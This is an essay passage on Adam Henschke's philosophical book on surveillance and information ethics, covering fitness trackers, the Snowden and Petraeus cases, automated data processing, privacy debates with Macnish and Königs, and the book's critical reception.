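In chapter 8, Henschke uses wearable health technology as his case, and his sources include the terms and conditions of Endomondo, an exercise app. The chapter's first section is called "Individuals as Willing Informational Agents". Someone who buys a tracker wants a record, unlike the woman who rang Melbourne. Suppose a runner wears a wristband that logs her steps, pulse and sleep, and she shares the results with her running club and her doctor.

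If the manufacturer passes them to an insurer, she has a privacy claim of the kind Nissenbaum and van den Hoven describe, because she was willing to share them with the club but not with the insurer. Van den Hoven observes that many people are content for others to use their medical data for medicine, but object when somebody uses it to refuse them a service or a mortgage.

Locke's argument works better here than in the car park. The runner bought the device, charges it and does the running, so the watcher and the watched are partly the same person. But the manufacturer wrote the software that turns her wrist movements into a step count, and it could claim a share for that. The Hegelian argument fits more easily. Margaret Radin, who developed Hegel's theory in "Property and Personhood" (1981), contrasts a jeweller who loses a ring with someone who loses her wedding ring. Insurance money makes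 up for the jeweller's loss, but not the wearer's. The record of five years of training may matter to the runner as the wedding ring does to its wearer, and a refund would not replace it if the manufacturer closed her account. This supports a right to keep her own copy, though not obviously a right to stop the manufacturer from having one.

Now suppose her step count drops sharply for six weeks because she is sitting with her dying father, and the insurer's software marks her as inactive. The data are correct, and she may have agreed to share them. Her best complaint is about recognition, since nobody asked her what the drop in her step count meant.

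Mainz would limit the runner's privacy claim further. He argues that inferring new information about someone does not violate her right to privacy if the information behind the inference was legitimately obtained. His example is Facebook inferring your politics from what it legitimately knows about your friends. If he is right, a manufacturer that infers from the runner's pulse that she is pregnant has not violated her right to privacy. She could still complain if it used the inference to harm her or treat her unfairly, as van den Hoven's example of the Dutch register shows. Henschke's case is therefore stronger if it rests on several kinds of claim rather than on privacy alone.

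Some of the damage from trackers falls outside all of these claims. Allhoff and Henschke discuss Strava, a fitness app that published a world map of a billion of its users' activities. The map revealed which buildings on military bases were most used and where soldiers went jogging. Even if every runner had agreed to the map, owned her own record and received proper respect, the map would have exposed colleagues on the same base who had never worn a tracker. *Turning Privacy Inside Out* (2019), by the legal scholar Julie Cohen, blames privacy's most persistent institutional failures on an insistence on individual control, and recommends focusing on how people design and run systems. Allhoff and Henschke likewise see a role for governments in setting minimum security standards for connected devices, but ask whether it makes sense to impose strict standards on every jogger because a few are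 soldiers.

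## What does the book say about state and commercial surveillance, and how was it received?

In chapter 9, *On Institutions* (2017), Henschke turns from one person's claims over her own records to the separate question of what a government may do with the records of millions of people. His example is Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor and copied documents from the National Security Agency. Newspapers began to publish them in June 2013. The first story revealed a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give the agency its customers' call records every day. These records were metadata, much of which most people would call innocuous.

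Only the headings of this chapter are public. The longest section, "A Taxonomy of Harms", fills about fourteen of its thirty-five pages. In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, the philosopher Peter Königs (2022) refers readers to Henschke's pages on one of the categories, "Deliberative Information Harms", after noting that states have used surveillance to stifle free speech, pursue dissidents and persecute marginalised people. The category therefore probably covers deliberate harms. Macnish also mentions violations of privacy and the abuse of property, so Henschke applies the claims from his earlier chapters here.

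Sorting harms is useful because a safeguard against one kind may not prevent another. A law against persecuting dissidents would not have stopped the NSA employees who, according to reports Königs cites, used the agency's tools to spy on their partners. It also would not have prevented the security breaches that exposed the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians.

Those are failures of access, and Henschke's next section is headed "Informational Access." Whatever he says there, the Snowden case is a good reason to treat access separately, because it shows that a minister can truthfully say who has permission to see a database without knowing who will see it. An outside contractor copied some of the NSA's most sensitive files, so the agency could hardly promise that nobody would ever misuse the phone records.

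Henschke ends the chapter by returning to Snowden under the heading "Harms, Benefits and Distribution". Distribution matters because a programme can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair. As an invented example, suppose 100 people in a country of 20 million are plotting an attack, and software flags 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 plotters and about 20,000 innocent people. If the software relies on calls to a particular country, most of those innocent people will be migrants and their families. Many of them will be flagged again next year, and they will bear the harm of a programme that makes everyone else slightly safer.

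Real surveillance has often targeted some groups more than others, too. In *Privacy in Public*, the philosopher Titus Stahl (2020) describes how New York police photographed individual participants in a 2015 protest at Grand Central Station and kept records of their movements. Groups associated with Black Lives Matter had organised the protest. Decades earlier, the FBI closely watched the leaders of the civil rights movement.

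### "Surveillance Is Good"

The conclusion opens with a section called "Surveillance Is Good", a surprising title straight after a chapter on harms. The section is only about a page long, and the heading doesn't show how far Henschke means it. In *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency*, a volume they edited, Macnish and Henschke (2023) place the 2017 book among works that seek balance in judging surveillance by states and companies, in a literature that is mostly critical. They also distinguish surveillance as control from surveillance as care, such as tracing the contacts of an infected person. So Henschke probably means that surveillance can do good. That is far from the view of J. S. Taylor, whom Königs quotes as wanting the state to watch all its citizens "at all times and in all places".

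The next heading is "Justifying the Use of Personal Information: What's the Point?" Asking why information is collected is a sensible test, but it rules out little. Catching terrorists is a good purpose, and someone might still wonder why a phone company should keep a retired dentist's records for two years. A defender will reply that nobody knows in advance whose records will matter. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify keeping everything about everyone, so a good purpose can't be enough.

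Henschke's practical response is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed in the 1990s. Its practitioners identify the people a technology will affect, including non-users, find out what matters to them, and adjust the design accordingly. Henschke pairs this approach with virtual identities in one heading, and the previous heading ends with "Disaggregation". One way to combine these ideas, though not necessarily his, is to build systems that make separate pieces of information hard to join.

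A phone company could, for instance, file each customer's calls under a random code that changes every month. A separate office would keep the list linking codes to names and release an entry only on a warrant. Engineers could still find faults and plan capacity, but an analyst could not easily work out how one woman spent her evenings over a year. It would still be possible, because someone who calls her mother every Sunday and the same pizzeria every Friday produces a recognisable pattern under any code. The designers would have to consider what others could piece together from the records, which they would miss if they only checked how sensitive each field is.

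Allhoff and Henschke point out that designing devices to be more secure makes it harder for them to communicate, which is what people bought them for. It could also encourage each manufacturer to build a closed system, producing what they call a "splinternet of things". Security features also raise the price, and the cheapest product tends to sell best in an unregulated market, so designers are unlikely to protect people unless governments make them.

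Macnish and Henschke cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which we can't know all the social effects of a technology until it is in use, and by then it is often too late to reverse them. It is especially serious for virtual identities, because what a record reveals depends on the other records available. Someone designing a loyalty card in 1995 couldn't have known what other data a retailer would be able to combine with the card's records twenty years later.

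### Petraeus and the companies

Henschke's argument about aggregation doesn't depend on who does the aggregating, and Macnish considers the book applicable to both the public and private sectors. States and companies often use the same records. In the Petraeus case, state investigators matched connection data from a Gmail account with hotel stays, using records that Google and the hotels kept for their own purposes.

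Petraeus had been director of the CIA, so few people were better placed to avoid exposure. He left messages as unsent drafts, a trick terrorists have also used. Allhoff and Henschke use his case to show that encrypting content is not enough, because the metadata can still expose people.

To illustrate how quickly this works with invented numbers, suppose somebody opened the account from three hotels in three cities on three different nights, and each hotel had 300 guests. The first login leaves 300 candidates. If one in a thousand of them would have been at the second hotel on the right night by coincidence, investigators should expect 0.3 coincidental matches. If the same odds apply to the third hotel, they should expect 0.0003. A name on all three guest lists is therefore almost certainly the right one, and investigators can find it without reading the drafts. The metadata reveals who used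 the account, but it would not show by itself whether the two were lovers or just a general and a biographer working together.

American law now protects some metadata more than Abbott's comparison with an envelope would suggest. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had used records from phone masts to place a suspect near several robberies. As Allhoff and Henschke report, the Supreme Court held that the police should have obtained a warrant first. The ruling restricts police access to the records but doesn't stop the phone company from keeping them.

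Companies can't arrest people, but they may be able to observe them in places where the police rarely can. An Amazon Echo has to listen all the time to recognise the word "Alexa". Some smart televisions have sent data from cameras and microphones in people's homes to the manufacturers' servers without clear consent. Allhoff and Henschke accept that profiling "can well be good business practice", but say it can still be invasive. If Henschke's argument is right, a company has to justify the picture it can build from the information it collects, even if each item is trivial. Allhoff and Henschke concede that companies may pass the cost of regulation on to customers.

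### When only machines handle the data

A company or an agency can also argue in its defence that no employee ever looks at most of the data. Software compares the records and flags a tiny fraction of them for someone to see. If no person learns anything about the woman who rang Melbourne, it isn't clear that she has lost any privacy.

Henschke and Macnish both addressed this in *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance* (2020), a special issue of the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics* edited by Königs. In his article, *Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance*, Henschke responds by distinguishing interpersonal from political privacy. A system without human operators does not necessarily violate interpersonal privacy, but it may violate political privacy if a state uses it for surveillance. He adds that new technology may give us reason to rethink what privacy is, as well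 as to protect it.

Macnish agrees that automated collection need not reduce anyone's privacy, but doesn't add a political notion to make up for it. He thinks people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information. In his main example, as Königs recounts it, a woman leaves her diary in a coffee shop and gets it back from a stranger who has had it for thirty minutes. She had no control over its contents during that time, but if the stranger never opened it, she seems to have lost no privacy. Macnish regards software as being like the stranger because it lacks "semantic understanding", which means it processes words without grasping their meaning. He still thinks mass surveillance is wrong, but for other reasons.

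The legal scholar Ian Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, had taken the opposite view. He describes a received view that robots and AI systems don't matter to privacy law because they aren't sentient and lack human-level cognition. Kerr replies that such systems can diminish our privacy without human intervention, and that some already do. Macnish's comparison has also become harder to rely on since 2020. Whether or not we call it understanding, a language model can now read a year of somebody's messages and answer detailed questions about them, which is more than the stranger could do with a closed diary.

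Königs thinks that the dispute over the word "privacy" matters less than the participants suppose. He proposes two terms instead: people lose "control privacy" when they lose control over their information, and "access privacy" when somebody actually sees it. As Königs notes, this differs from Henschke's distinction, which is about the relationships in which these things happen. A neighbour and a police officer who read your diary both reduce your access privacy, but only the officer acts for the state.

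To find out whether a loss of control matters in itself, Königs imagines a perfectly benevolent democracy that collects data on a vast scale. There is no risk of illicit access or leaks, and this government and all later ones will use the data only to enforce laws justly. Königs admits that he would still feel uneasy, but he thinks this is because every surveillance system we know of is worse. He concludes that it would be irrational to object, so losing control is bad only because of what it might lead to. He thinks access is different, because virtuous officials who read your letters would harm you even if they could never tell anyone, although he concedes that he is relying largely on intuition.

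The thought experiment is persuasive partly because Königs removes almost everything that people fear about surveillance. He knows this, and spends most of his article on the real world. His main worry is that states will use surveillance to enforce laws they have no right to enforce. Democracies can decay, and even a healthy one may punish minor offences too harshly. He quotes Snowden's remark that "total automated enforcement" of rules on pet ownership or home businesses would be intolerable. Taiwan's "digital fence" during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how such enforcement can work. It tracked the phones of people in mandatory quarantine and notified the authorities when somebody left the designated site. The system restricted people's movements even if no official ever looked at where they had been.

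Stahl gives a reason to object to surveillance even if no one abuses it. Citizens can govern themselves only if they can deliberate freely in public, and he argues that surveillance of public political speech undermines their ability to speak as they intend. If so, the benevolent democracy's surveillance would cause a harm that Königs overlooks, at least if it recorded protests. Stahl's argument also offers one explanation of what a political notion of privacy could protect, although he does not present it as a defence of Henschke.

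Henschke's division is less helpful when applied to companies. If software at the runner's insurer raises her premium without any employee seeing her file, no person has learned anything about her, and the insurer is not a state. She is clearly worse off, but neither of the two notions obviously covers her case.

### Reception

Macnish's 2018 review seems to be the only substantial one. He expects the book to frustrate readers from surveillance studies, where sociologists have done much of the work. He objects that Henschke omits the term "data double", treats surveillance as a form of investigation, and ignores Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, who understood it as a form of control. Foucault's best-known example is a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and therefore behave as if one always is.

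This objection is more serious than a complaint about missing references, because a theory about aggregated information does little to explain why people act differently when they believe they are being watched. A dummy camera over a shop door records nothing, so nobody can use it to build a virtual identity, but people who believe it works will still change how they behave.

Macnish sees a bigger omission in Henschke's developing an ethics of surveillance without referring to Eric Stoddart, Gary Marx or David Lyon, who had already written on the subject. He finds the book "somewhat out of touch with current scholarship" as a result, and the harms in its third part "not particularly novel". He also predicts that many social scientists will doubt the whole method, since they may think the harms are too obvious to need an ethical theory, let alone a theory of what information is.

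Macnish replies to the social scientists that Henschke wants to explain why we should take the harms seriously, especially when they result from trivial acts that seem justifiable. This is a fair defence, since the harms were not obvious to Abbott and, as Macnish points out, people have contested all of Henschke's conclusions to some degree. Macnish also had reservations about the chapter on privacy, but he calls the book "a highly significant work" and the first serious, full-length philosophical examination of surveillance. Calling it the first is generous, since Macnish's own *The Ethics of Surveillance: An Introduction* came out at about the same time.

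Macnish found it hard to imagine that future works could ignore the book, but later writers have mostly cited it only in passing. Königs mentions it in several footnotes, for example to support his view that we shouldn't get bogged down in definitions of privacy, but he doesn't assess the argument about virtual identities. The 2020 article has been treated similarly. The philosophy index PhilPapers has recorded two works that cite it, Königs's article and a chapter by Jessica Wolfendale in a volume that Henschke co-edited, though such indexes miss many citations. Few works published since 2023 appear to discuss the book's central argument in detail.

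Macnish, who reviewed the book, later edited a volume on emergencies with Henschke. Their introduction refers to Lyon, Marx and Stoddart, whose absence Macnish had regretted in his review. It focuses on the surveillance that governments introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, particularly the phone apps that warned people of possible exposure. Early estimates suggested that 60% of the population would have to adopt an app for it to succeed, and Macnish and Henschke doubt that a government could guarantee this without coercion.

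Some of the book's concerns recur in this new setting. The editors reject an "unsophisticated consequentialism" that would choose whatever saves the most lives, and devote the last of the volume's three parts to ethics by design. They observe that tracing apps need not record conversations or even locations. A government could still use many of these apps to identify gatherings, and perhaps the activists who attended, so data that seem harmless in a health app could become politically sensitive.

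Unlike some contributors, Tom Sorell argues that pandemic surveillance differs morally from the bulk collection that the NSA and GCHQ carried out, because it rests on well-established sciences and may save many more lives. He would judge it mainly by the quality of the testing that goes with it. Henschke's own chapter is subtitled "Covid-19 and Surveillance as Justifiable but Abnormal". If such surveillance is abnormal, a government should presumably stop it once the emergency is over, but the editors give a reason to doubt that it will. The United States government kept special powers it acquired after the 11 September 2001 attacks, even after the original enemy was gone.
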